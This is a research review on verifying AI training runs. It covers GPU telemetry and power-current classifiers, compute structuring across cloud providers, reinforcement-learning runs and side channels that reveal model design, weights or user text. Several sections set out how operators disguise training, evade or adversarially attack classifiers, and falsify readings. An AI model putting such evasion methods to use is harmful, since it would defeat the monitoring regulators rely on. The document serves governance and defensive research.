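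Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a two-day demonstration in which the company Macrocosmos trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 GPUs in five US data centres. The run stopped after 1.1 billion tokens, so it took only about 6.6 × 10^20 operations, less than a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's total. Its design would be easier to trace than Covenant-72B's, though, because each GPU held only one section of the model and had to keep passing intermediate results directly to others, which connected the GPUs throughout training.

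How much these methods matter depends on who uses them. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier models. Their computation was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible but doubts that independent groups will gather enough chips this decade. Spreading a run across eight sites instead of one also weakens the model about as much as dividing its training computation by 1.5.

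A company that already owns several large data centres would not need to gather chips. Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, frontier runs could become much harder to detect physically within a decade. Ansari also reports Mueller's more sceptical argument that AI computing is ordinary distributed computing, and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computing in general.

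### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, most of the chips may be used only to generate answers and never exchange gradients. They need a fresh copy of the weights from time to time, but they can work with a version a few steps old. They don't have to keep pace with one another or with the chips that update the weights.

Prime Intellect used this arrangement to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines contributed, and Epoch AI reports that the generating side used four times as much computation as the training side. A verifier who followed only the gradient exchanges would have found a fifth of the run's computation.

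The generating chips are connected to the run by the weights they receive and the text they send back. With 16-bit numbers, each copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 GB, while the text is tiny by comparison. A chatbot service also loads weights and sends out text, but it has little reason to load a slightly different model every few minutes or hours. Repeated deliveries of new weights could therefore be a useful sign that chips belong to a training run, although a company could use the same chips to serve customers between deliveries.

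Whether a chip belongs to a training run depends partly on what its output is used for. Suppose a company serves a chatbot for a month and later trains a new model on the answers. The chips' activity during that month would have been the same if the company had deleted the answers. The EU guidelines count the computation used to generate private training data as part of training, so a verifier would have to find out what happened to the text after it left the chips.

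### Runs across several providers

A developer can also divide a run among cloud companies so that each sees only a part. Researchers call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit. The parts can run one after another, each continuing from the weights the last one saved, or at the same time, with the sites exchanging updates.

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) argue that cloud companies could catch both. Their method first checks each customer's workloads against thresholds for total computation, speed and bandwidth between servers. A workload that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potentially training. They suggest a total computation threshold of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the legal limit, so that the method can detect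 fairly small parts of a run.

The method then adds up the computation in each customer's flagged workloads. It combines workloads that ran in sequence, and those that ran at the same time if they exchanged enough data. If the total passes the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, an inspector investigates. Seferis and Fist argue that developers cannot evade this by disguising their workloads, because they can add fake activity but cannot remove the computation that training needs.

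Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and that these companies can measure these quantities, know who their customers are, and report large workloads to one another or to a central body. They also assume that developers want to finish within about 18 months. They would count slowing a run to three years or more as success, since the resulting model would be out of date.

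Identity checks and shared reports are the method's weakest points. It groups workloads by customer, so if a developer appears under different names at two companies, nobody will add the parts together. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, data volumes and internet addresses might reveal parallel parts, but this will probably be difficult unless providers share information. Seferis and Fist consider sharing technically easy and see the main obstacle as political, because sharing would require cooperation between the US, the EU and China.

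Each host also has to recognise possible training. Seferis and Fist accept many false alarms to avoid missing a run, reasoning that there are few companies to inspect. But 10,000 H100s can theoretically perform 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, so any large serving cluster would be flagged for possible training within two days. The method could give regulators a sensible list of customers to investigate, but it would be much less useful for working out which of a large AI company's chips had trained a particular model.

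Seferis and Fist did not test the method on real workloads. They acknowledged that it would fail if the parts of a run could train with almost no communication, but they doubted that low-communication methods would scale, citing experiments with models of up to a billion parameters. Covenant-72B, which was trained with such a method, is 72 times that size. Its training run still exchanged gigabytes of data every 21 minutes, which fits their claim that such runs leave a regular trace. However, 2 GB is an ordinary upload for a cloud customer, so the trace would be useful only to a provider that already suspected training.

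### Testing on shared clusters

A convincing test would use a large cluster with many tenants and a complete, sealed list of which chips worked on which model. Investigators would have to reconstruct the list using only the switch records, rack power readings or allocation logs. Scoring each source separately would show whether power readings add anything to switch records. The score should be the share of each run's operations that investigators assigned correctly, because missing a few idle chips matters less than missing the chips that generated most of the training text.

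Jiang and colleagues' 19 jobs are a good model for the simplest test. A harder test would include runs that restart on different servers, reinforcement learning, large serving jobs and two jobs on the same machines. It should also include a run across two sites that exchange updates through outside storage, with load smoothing switched on at one of them.

The claim about several providers needs its own experiment. Two or more cloud companies could host parts of known training runs alongside their normal customers' work, then search for those runs separately and again with pooled records. Comparing the results would show how much detection depends on sharing records. The companies could also repeat the search with customers' names removed to measure how much it depends on identity checks.

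## Can any layer tell training from inference?

Seferis and Fist's plan for catching runs split among several cloud companies works only if each company can recognise possible training on its own chips. Enforcing a treaty that allowed serving models but banned training them would require the same ability. Researchers have tested two sources of evidence in detail, the readings a chip reports about itself and the current in its supply cable. For each, they record data from chips doing known work, and a program called a classifier learns which patterns go with which kind of work.

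### Sorting jobs that nobody is hiding

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published recordings of 3,430 labelled jobs from an MIT supercomputer and invited others to identify which of 26 neural-network designs each job was running. Each recording covered about a minute of seven GPU readings, including utilisation, memory use, temperature and power. They wanted to help supercomputer managers match jobs to hardware.

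The best classifier was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for random guessing. It was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, and it used only 28 numbers describing how the readings varied and moved together. On data from the first minute of a job, no classifier did much better than 83 per cent, probably because many jobs start by loading data similarly. These scores may be a little too high because the data contain about five GPU recordings per job, so recordings of the same job could be in both the training set and the test set.

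All the labelled jobs were training jobs, so the challenge could not show whether the same readings can distinguish training from inference. Ansari says classifiers built on the MIT data identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but Tang and colleagues report no such result.

### Slow readings from the chip

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against operators who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari did so two months later, using the nine coarse readings that every recent Nvidia driver provides once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise the training.

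Average readings are a poor way to tell training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 and found that 101 did about as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does. Prefill could match training almost exactly. Decode was still easy to distinguish because it generates so much memory traffic.

The classifier therefore uses changes in the readings over time. From each window of 5 to 60 seconds, it calculates 166 features, such as how regularly power rises and falls and how quickly memory fills up. One random forest separates AI work from other work. A second separates AI training from inference, and it uses no absolute levels of power or memory so that it doesn't memorise particular chips or models.

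With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It correctly identified 98.9 per cent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other windows as training. It did almost as well with five-second windows. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data and tested on it, accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99 per cent.

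The 98.2 per cent figure includes disguised runs, but the classifier could learn from other runs that used the same disguise. A regulator should care more about how well it works on new disguises. To measure this, Rahman and Tajdari grouped their disguises into 20 families and left one family at a time out of the classifier's training data.

| Class of disguise | Caught by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Caught by a classifier that had seen other disguises |
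|---|---|---|
| Changing how heavily the chip works | 0–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory | 18% | 98% |
| Imitating or mixing in other work | 18–36% | 99–100% |
| Making training resemble inference | 52–100% | 87–100% |
| Combining several methods | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading the work over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

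The average detection rate on unseen families was 95.2 per cent without the attacks that exploited knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2 per cent with them. (A later paper, by Gargiulo and Kulp, gives this average as 98.2 per cent, which is actually the accuracy on all the runs together.)

In the hardest tests, the evader could study the previous version of the classifier, and its attacks escaped that version up to 94 per cent of the time. Rahman and Tajdari then retrained the classifier on some of these attacks, and it caught 43 to 87 per cent of the kinds it had not been trained on. They compare these tests to a disaster in which a developer steals the regulator's classifier. But they have released their classifier publicly, so a regulator who used that version should expect such attacks. Training a private version and continually changing it would be safer.

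The most encouraging result is that the classifier identified training on several GPUs at least 99.6 per cent of the time. Rahman and Tajdari think it learned to recognise the exchange of weights and gradients. None of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier presumably detected the exchange indirectly, through its effect on power and utilisation. Accuracy on this case is important because frontier training always uses many GPUs. However, the tests covered at most eight GPUs in one machine, and the inference runs did not include a service with many simultaneous users.

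Training on a token takes about three times the energy of inference on it, because of the backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari also argue that this physical difference helps the verifier, but a power reading doesn't show how many tokens the chip processed. A chip that trains on one million tokens might use about as much energy as one that processes prompts totalling three million. The difference is therefore useful only if the verifier has a trustworthy token count from another source.

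A second meter helped by revealing work that the GPU's own power readings missed. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared those readings with those of a smart plug at the wall. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer drew about 68 to 80 watts. Under several of the disguises, it drew 180 to 230 watts because they kept the main processor busy.

All these results assume that nobody has falsified the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* looks at what a verifier can do when it trusts neither the chip nor the host computer. The verifier sends the GPU puzzles, such as large matrix multiplications, and times the answers. Slow answers suggest that other work is occupying the chip. But a chip can be just as busy serving a model as training one, so this method is better at detecting that a chip is in use than at determining what it is being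 used for.

### The optimizer update in the supply current

Gargiulo and Kulp used their electrical current probe to make 930 ordinary five-second recordings on one H200. Of these, 510 were of training and 170 were of inference, using 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The other 250 were of non-AI work. The classifier sorted the recordings into these three groups with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. Labelling every recording as training would have been 55 per cent accurate.

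The optimizer update stands out most because it uses the chip differently from the rest of training. In a large matrix multiplication, the chip uses each number it fetches from memory many times, while in an update it does only a little arithmetic on each number and writes the result back. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, so it reads four numbers per weight (the weight, its gradient and the two averages) and writes three. With 16-bit numbers, it moves 14 bytes per weight for about ten operations.

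Training includes a weight update, which inference does not. For a model with 14 billion parameters, each update would require the chip to move 196 GB of data. An H200 can move about 4.8 TB a second, so the update would take at least 0.04 seconds. The arithmetic units spend most of that time waiting for data, so the current drops. A larger share of the signal is also at low frequencies during the update than during the passes before it.

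In a large cluster, this sign could be much fainter because developers often divide the optimizer's work among the chips. The AI company Reflection did this when training its Beam model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model has 501 billion parameters, and the first stage of training used 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. If the work was spread evenly, each GPU updated about 82 million weights. Even with 32-bit numbers, that would take only about 0.3 milliseconds, much less than the 2-millisecond blocks in which Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier summarises the current. A verifier might have to rely more on the pauses when chips exchange gradients, which a test on one GPU can't reproduce.

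Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four strategies. They trained the classifier on three strategies at a time and tested it on the one left out. It detected three of the four strategies at least 99 per cent of the time.

The fourth strategy mixes inference with the training of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model frozen. Updating so few weights leaves only a brief trace in the current. The classifier caught this strategy 48 to 88 per cent of the time (a 95 per cent confidence interval). Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that checks for the short drop in current during an update, which raised detection to between 98 and 100 per cent. They tuned the rule to add no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it did add some on recordings left out of the tuning.

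The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures. A three-month run would therefore take between four and ten months. Rahman and Tajdari call their own disguises economically unviable at frontier scale. That may be right for a company racing its competitors, but it seems too strong for a government. Even ten months is well within the 18 months that Seferis and Fist assume a developer would accept.

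The biggest gap in the recordings is decode, the stage of inference in which a model produces its answer. For inference, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only passes of the kind used in prefill. Prefill is a sensible hard case because it looks more like training than decode does. But most chatbots also spend much of their time on decode, so a classifier needs to handle both.

Kimpson later tested two versions of the published classifier on new recordings from an H200, made with a slower sampling rate and a much smaller model. The version trained without disguises wrongly flagged only 2.4 per cent of prefill windows as training, but it missed every window of one run in which training shared the chip with inference. The version trained on disguises caught that run, but it also labelled all the prefill as training. Kimpson's set-up differed from the original in several ways, so these results don't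 overturn the published ones, but they do show that a classifier with high accuracy in one laboratory can fail badly in another. A verifier using either version would have had no way to tell from it which failure to expect.

### False alarms across 100,000 chips

If a verifier monitored 100,000 chips and none of them were training, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would wrongly flag about 3,100 of them in every 30-second window, because its false-positive rate is 3.1 per cent.

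Now suppose that 1,000 of the chips are secretly being used for training. The classifier would flag about 989 of those and about 3,070 of the other chips, so three out of four flags would be wrong. This happens even though the classifier is as accurate as before, because chips that aren't training are so much more common.

The verifier can do much better by pooling results over time, as Kimpson's monitor does by waiting for three flagged windows out of five. If each window had an independent 3.1 per cent chance of a false flag, the chance of at least three in five would be

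10 × 0.031³ × 0.969² + 5 × 0.031⁴ × 0.969 + 0.031⁵ ≈ 0.0003

That would reduce the 3,100 false flags to about 28 false alarms in any set of five windows. But errors tend to cluster. In Kimpson's tests, a conventional classifier wrongly flagged at most about 1.5 per cent of decode windows. If those errors had been independent, the three-in-five rule should have produced about one alarm every eight hours, but it produced three in 28.5 minutes. This was partly because the windows overlapped, so neighbouring ones shared most of their data.

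Pooling over chips is even more powerful if the verifier knows which chips are working together. If errors are independent, the classifier would flag about 31 chips in a group of 1,000 that isn't training. It would flag about 430 if the group were training with the disguise that Rahman and Tajdari found hardest to detect. That difference is large enough that a classifier that is mediocre on one chip could be excellent on a large run.

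But chips in a group that isn't training usually do the same work too. If a company's serving software looks like training, the classifier might flag all 1,000 chips, hour after hour. More readings wouldn't help, because the classifier would make the same mistake on each one. This happened on a much smaller scale with Kimpson's prefill.

A verifier needs to know how many kinds of legitimate work the classifier consistently misclassifies, as well as how many windows it gets wrong. Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06 per cent error rate could mean that every workload causes an occasional error, or that a few workloads cause nearly all of them. Their data include 40 kinds of inference. Even if the classifier consistently misclassified none of the 40, it might still do so for as many as 7 per cent of all kinds, and that assumes the 40 are a fair sample of what companies run. An inspector could resolve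 a persistent false alarm by examining that workload once and adding it to the classifier's training data, or by checking the work against an operator's declaration.

### Training runs that consist mostly of inference

Even a perfect classifier would have trouble with reinforcement learning, because most of the chips in a run may be doing inference. Reflection trained Beam with reinforcement learning for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs. For every GPU that updated the model, another 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs generated answers for the model to learn from. A perfect classifier would therefore have correctly labelled about four-fifths of the chips as doing inference, even though all of them were part of a training run.

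Inference was a large part of Beam's training. The first stage, on ordinary text, took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, or about 135,000 GPU-days. If all 10,500 GPUs ran throughout the four weeks of reinforcement learning, that stage used about 294,000 GPU-days. Inference would then have taken more than half of the GPU time across the two stages.

How much this matters depends on the rule. A verifier enforcing a ban on updating weights would need to find only the GPUs that updated them, at most 1,920 in Beam's case. To enforce a limit on total training computation, it would also need to count the run's other GPUs, which a classifier would have mislabeled as inference.

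Beam's answer-generating GPUs also did a lot of prefill. Many tasks involved long exchanges with software tools, and the model had to process new input at each turn. When new weights arrived partway through a task, the GPUs also had to reprocess the earlier text. Through much of the run, they processed more new input tokens than they generated. Since prefill is the kind of inference that most resembles training, a classifier might flag some of these chips, though for the wrong reason.

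Smaller runs often use the same chips for both jobs, generating a batch of answers and then training on it. The 2026 survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* measured a model with 32 billion parameters and found that generation took 49 per cent of each step on average, or 58 per cent when the answers were longer. *NgramRL* (2026) notes that the share can exceed 70 per cent.

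In reinforcement learning, generating answers, scoring them, learning from them and transferring the new weights can all draw different amounts of power, according to *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026). A classifier with short windows might detect the alternation between these stages. But if a chip spent 60 per cent of its time generating answers, a simple majority vote over the whole day's windows would mislabel it as serving users.

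### Both kinds of work on one chip

*CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) describes software that runs answer generation and learning at the same time on every GPU, instead of alternating between them. The two jobs can share a GPU efficiently because generation mainly uses memory bandwidth and learning mainly uses arithmetic. On H100s, the tensor cores were active 10 per cent of the time during generation alone, 56 per cent during learning alone and 51 per cent when the chip did both. By that measure, the combined work looks much like ordinary training.

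Yang and colleagues ran training and inference side by side to save time. In their tests, CTRL trained 1.11 to 2.24 times as fast as the better of two existing systems. This arrangement is also one of the disguises that Kimpson tested. If honest developers adopted it for speed, a verifier could not treat it as evidence of cheating.

CTRL also moves the optimizer update from the GPU to the server's main processor. A probe on the GPU's cable would then miss the drop in current that Gargiulo and Kulp found useful. A meter covering the whole server could still register the processor's work, much as the smart plug did in Rahman and Tajdari's tests. Neither study included training runs that used reinforcement learning, so nobody yet knows how well their classifiers would work on systems like CTRL.

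### Adapters and continual updates

Adapters raise a different problem, because freezing the original model weakens two signs of training. The backward pass takes less arithmetic, and the optimizer has far fewer weights to update. The classifiers in both studies still generally recognised undisguised adapter training. Detection fell sharply only when the evader mixed it with a lot of inference.

Failing to detect adapter training would rarely matter under a rule based on total computation. Training an adapter for a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 2.8 × 10^20 operations, less than 1/300,000 of the threshold in the US state laws. The failure would matter much more under a treaty that banned all training, because a developer could use an adapter to give an approved model new abilities.

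A company that continually updates its model can use ordinary customer sessions as training data. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the software company Cursor does this with Composer, its coding model. Cursor serves the model to customers, collects billions of tokens from their sessions and turns their reactions into a training signal. It then updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

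The customers would have needed those answers anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the serving should count as training. In a reinforcement learning run, the chips that generate answers keep receiving slightly different weights, which might otherwise help identify them. Cursor's practice weakens this clue, because Composer's servers may receive new weights several times a day while doing ordinary work for paying customers. A verifier could probably still find the chips that calculate the updates, but it would need Cursor's data records to learn which customers' sessions went into those updates.

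## Can hardware readings show what model is being trained?

Once a verifier has found the chips that are updating a model's weights, it may still need to know what the model is learning. The 2023 US executive order, for instance, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. A run of 10^24 operations therefore had to be reported if the data were mainly gene sequences, but not if they were ordinary text. O'Gara and colleagues call answering such questions "detailed workload verification" and treat it as a separate task from counting operations or classifying workloads. Their examples include checking whether a dataset contains material relevant to building weapons.

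### Numbers without labels

The chip receives each token as a number, uses that number to find a row in a table of weights, and does only arithmetic after that. Row 5,000 might stand for "virus" in one model and "violin" in another, but the chip reads the same memory address in both cases. The list matching rows to words is in a separate file, which the chip doesn't need for its calculations.

The training objective is just as hard to infer from hardware readings. In reinforcement learning, the grader's score reaches the chip as a number that scales the gradient. In the simplest version, a developer could reward harmful answers instead of harmless ones by reversing the sign of every score. For the same batch of answers, the chips would perform the same operations, but the weights would move in the opposite direction.

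### Runs that look alike

Consider a protein model and a language model. Both can use the transformer, the design behind most language models, but the protein model reads amino acids instead of fragments of words. Proteins are built from 20 standard amino acids, while Llama 3.1 70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The size of the vocabulary affects the model's last multiplication, which scores every possible next token. In Llama, that step takes

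2 × 8,192 × 128,256 ≈ 2.1 billion operations per token

in the forward pass, out of about 140 billion. In a protein model of the same size, it would take almost none. A profiler that recorded the size of every multiplication would show the difference, but a power meter would be very unlikely to, because the step is only 1.5 per cent of the work. The developer of a protein model could also hide the difference by adding 128,000 unused entries to its vocabulary.

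It is even harder to tell whether a developer is training a model on harmless or dangerous data. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the same model on either a billion tokens of gardening advice or a billion tokens of instructions for growing pathogens. If the passages have the same lengths, the chips multiply tables of the same sizes in the same order. The numbers in the tables differ, which affects power slightly. In the A100 tests described earlier, operations on numbers chosen to use as much energy as possible took 1.88 times as much energy as operations on zeros. The difference between two kinds of ordinary English text should be far smaller.

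Readings also don't show whether the developer keeps the trained model. Kimpson's detector for undeclared work flagged every window of a training run, whether the program applied its updates or discarded them.

Despite this result, the two kinds of run may still differ physically. Kimpson's detector gave similar scores to training and to non-AI programs, so it was a poor tool for comparing one kind of undeclared work with another. A detector built for the purpose might register, for example, that a program which never writes new weights to memory moves less data. But if an operator applied every update as usual and deleted the model at the end, there would be no difference to detect until the deletion.

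Companies have honest reasons to run training programs whose results they don't want, such as testing a new cluster, but a developer could also pass off a real run as a test. Traffic on the storage network would show whether the program saved checkpoints, but it couldn't show that the developer had later deleted every copy.

### What side channels have revealed

Research on the theft of AI models shows that physical measurements can reveal much more than how much work a chip is doing. A neural network runs one layer of calculations after another, and different kinds of layer load the chip differently. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable to recover the types, widths and order of a network's layers. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) recovered similar details from several metres away, even through walls.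 They separated the layers with 97.6 per cent accuracy and estimated their settings with 94.0 per cent accuracy.

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used the power and temperature readings that Nvidia's software gives to ordinary users, with no added sensor. Its classifiers identified model families with 95 per cent accuracy for language models and 91 per cent for vision models, using eight public models of each kind.

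Weights are much harder to recover. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes BarraCUDA, an attack that extracted weights from a small Nvidia computer after about 15 million recordings over ten days. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues extended this type of attack to tensor cores, using a two-layer network on another small Nvidia board. They also detected traces of a language model's weights from a metre away through glass. For that test, they used two million recordings, even though they assumed the attacker already knew seven weights and wanted only the eighth. They don't consider the long-range attack practical yet, and extracting a full model remains difficult even at close range.

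Text can leak through the choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied an open model that picks 4 of 32 experts for each token in each of 24 layers. Each layer has 35,960 possible picks, so the picks across all layers can easily distinguish the model's 201,088 tokens. From these picks alone, their decoder recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens in 32-token passages. They took the picks from the model's software rather than from hardware readings. *MoEcho* (2025) used side channels on processors and GPUs to find out which experts ran, then recovered users' prompts and the model's responses.

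*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how personal information can be inferred from a shared GPU's total power. Some models compress earlier conversation into a fixed-size summary, which affects how they process later requests. By measuring power while such a model answered requests that contained only public text, Fu and colleagues could infer a synthetic user's age.

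| Study | What the readings revealed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | Network design | A $3 sensor at the power cable; one query with a known input size and batch size |
| Xiao and colleagues | Network design | A receiver within 6 metres of a consumer GPU |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Model family and settings | An ordinary user account on the same GPU; earlier recordings of the candidate models |
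| Horvath and colleagues, at close range | Weights in a small network | A probe beside the exposed chip; control over the inputs |
| Nuriyev and Kulp | Text | A complete record of expert choices; examples from the same type of model to train the decoder |
| Fu and colleagues | A user's age | Power readings from a shared GPU; repeated requests in the user's session; calibration |

A verifier could have better access than most attackers, since an agreement could allow permanent sensors and calibration runs. But these experiments all measured inference. The forward pass in training uses the same layers, so the network's design should affect the readings there too. In a frontier run, though, each chip may hold only a small part of the model. A decoder that infers which experts are active would also go out of date as training changed the weights.

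Chaudhuri and colleagues' classifier chooses from a list of previously recorded models, which wouldn't include a new frontier model. Knowing the design would not identify the model either, because a model fine-tuned on pathogens can have the same design as the original. The most realistic use of side channels is probably to catch false declarations. If an operator declared a model with 40 layers and the trace showed 80, the verifier would have good reason to investigate.

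### Identification and confidentiality

Readings that help a verifier identify a model can also help a thief copy it. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their attack to Nvidia, the company replied that telemetry should be disabled for security-sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and GPUs divided among several users. A cloud company that followed this advice would protect its customers but would also remove readings that a verifier might want.

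Defences against outside sensors create the same problem. Horvath and colleagues recommend metal shielding against long-range attacks. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest adding dummy computation or making the choice of experts partly random. An owner could use any of these to guard against theft, and a verifier could not easily tell whether the owner also wanted to block inspection.

Slower readings are not necessarily safer. Chaudhuri and colleagues identified model families from only seven readings a second, taken over two minutes. Gargiulo and Kulp made much faster recordings to classify workloads, and those recordings may well contain details of the models that the researchers didn't try to extract. Metering a whole rack would hide more than slowing the sensor on one GPU, because the rack's readings mix the signals of many chips.

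Another option is a sealed sensor that classifies the workload on site, releases only the category and erases the recording. The developer would have to trust that the sensor kept nothing else, and the verifier would have to trust that the owner had not altered it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists privacy-preserving workload classification as unsolved and warns that governments could use hardware monitoring to watch individuals who are using their chips legitimately.

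### Signed software, hashes and confidential inspection

Other evidence could connect the arithmetic to a particular model and dataset. Trusted execution environments can sign a record of the program they loaded. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that this could help a developer prove that it used or avoided a particular dataset without showing the data to the verifier. This assumes that nobody has extracted the signing key and that someone trustworthy has read the program. The signed record must also cover the data, because the same program can train on gardening advice or on data about pathogens.

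Large clusters make this harder. When developers split a model's layers among chips, only some chips handle the original data, and the others receive intermediate results. A signed statement from one of those other chips would provide little information about the dataset. O'Gara and colleagues list verifying datasets on such systems as an open question.

Hashes could commit a developer to particular data and weights. If a developer gives the verifier hashes of its data files before training, it can't swap the files later without detection. The verifier still has to confirm that the run used those files, either by re-running segments or by relying on signed software that hashes the data as it loads. Hashes also don't reveal what a file contains. Changing one character gives a completely different hash, so a list of hashes of banned documents would miss a lightly edited copy. Weights have the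 same problem, because their hash changes with every update.

A verifier therefore has to inspect the contents. In a confidential inspection, the verifier's software examines the data or tests the model on isolated computers and releases only the result. The amount of computation should be manageable. A classifier with one billion parameters would need about 2.8 × 10^22 operations to process 14 trillion tokens, less than a thousandth of what it takes to train a 400-billion-parameter model on them. Deciding what counts as dangerous is harder, because a biology textbook and a weapons manual share a good deal of material. The inspection also works only if the developer presents the data it actually used, which the hashes and signed software would help confirm.

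None of this reveals what the developer will do with the weights. A verifier could record the hashes of approved models and check which weights the monitored chips load later. That could catch a developer that claimed to have discarded a model and then served it from those chips, but not one that moved the model to hidden chips.

### Run size and capability

Even a verifier that knew the model, the data and the exact number of operations could not reliably judge what the model could do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls software progress. A compute threshold based on one year's methods will therefore miss equally capable models trained later.

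Estimates of the speed of this progress differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a historical range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold, using a statistical method that places many benchmarks on a single scale. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, estimates 16- to 60-fold. A commenter objected that the high figures depend on models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used extra computation to make up for inefficient methods. If so, part of the gain came from replacing inefficient methods with ordinary ones, which developers can't repeat every year.

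*The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold and draws two consequences. Governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and small clusters that nobody monitors would start to matter. If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, then a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take

10^26 / g^t

after t years. For comparison, 100 H100s running for a year at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak perform about 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

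| Yearly reduction | Time until 10^25 operations are enough | Time until 100 H100s could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 4.0 years |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 2.4 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years |

A hundred H100s fit in 13 ordinary servers, which would be far easier to hide than a data centre. These times assume that progress continues at a constant rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about whether it will, especially after 2030, because energy and high-quality data may become scarce.

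Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations makes this a more immediate concern. backslashN argues that the disclosure undermines Plan A, the proposed US-China agreement. Plan A, backslashN says, would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them is monitored. Nesov replied that the disclosure covers only most of the models, so the largest may still have used more.

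Changes made after the main training run weaken the link further. According to Ansari, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation of the original training, and letting a model work longer on each answer can make it more capable without further training. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic still considers computation an important basis for AI research, but wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single runs.

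Verifiers would need more than hardware readings to measure capability more directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a model's prediction error before reinforcement learning. Kaplan points out that this measure leaves out the reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. No counter or meter records loss or skill at such tasks. To check them, a verifier would need access to the model to run it on text and problems the verifier chose.

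## How far can chip owners distort the readings?

O'Gara and colleagues list three ways a chip owner could try to hide a training run from hardware monitoring: falsifying the measurements, changing the pattern of the work, and dividing the work among several sites or cloud companies. Kimpson tested a fourth, corrupting the recordings of permitted work that a detector uses for comparison. Each attack affects different layers and needs a different safeguard.

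| What the owner makes false | Evidence affected | Evidence not affected | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report | Chip counters, the owner's meters and switches, scheduler logs | Meters and network taps that the verifier controls | Signed readings or independent instruments |
| The physical behaviour of the work | Patterns in chip activity, power and traffic | Records of which chips a job held, and for how long | Longer observation; re-running declared work |
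| The baseline | Any detector that compares new readings with recorded ones | Direct counts, such as kilowatt-hours or bytes | Witnessed recordings and control tests |
| The set of chips under watch | Every layer at the unwatched site | Chip sales records, intelligence | Tracking chips from the factory |

### Four kinds of distortion

A false report changes the reading without changing the work. Rahman acknowledges in a Manifund funding proposal, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, that software on the host server could feed false readings to the classifier Rahman built with Tajdari, and plans to add physical sensors. Chip makers could instead protect the path from counter to verifier, sign the readings and verify the monitoring software, but a signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware that protects the signing key. Researchers have repeatedly broken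 the secure areas of Intel and AMD processors, and more recently Nvidia's version, at low cost.

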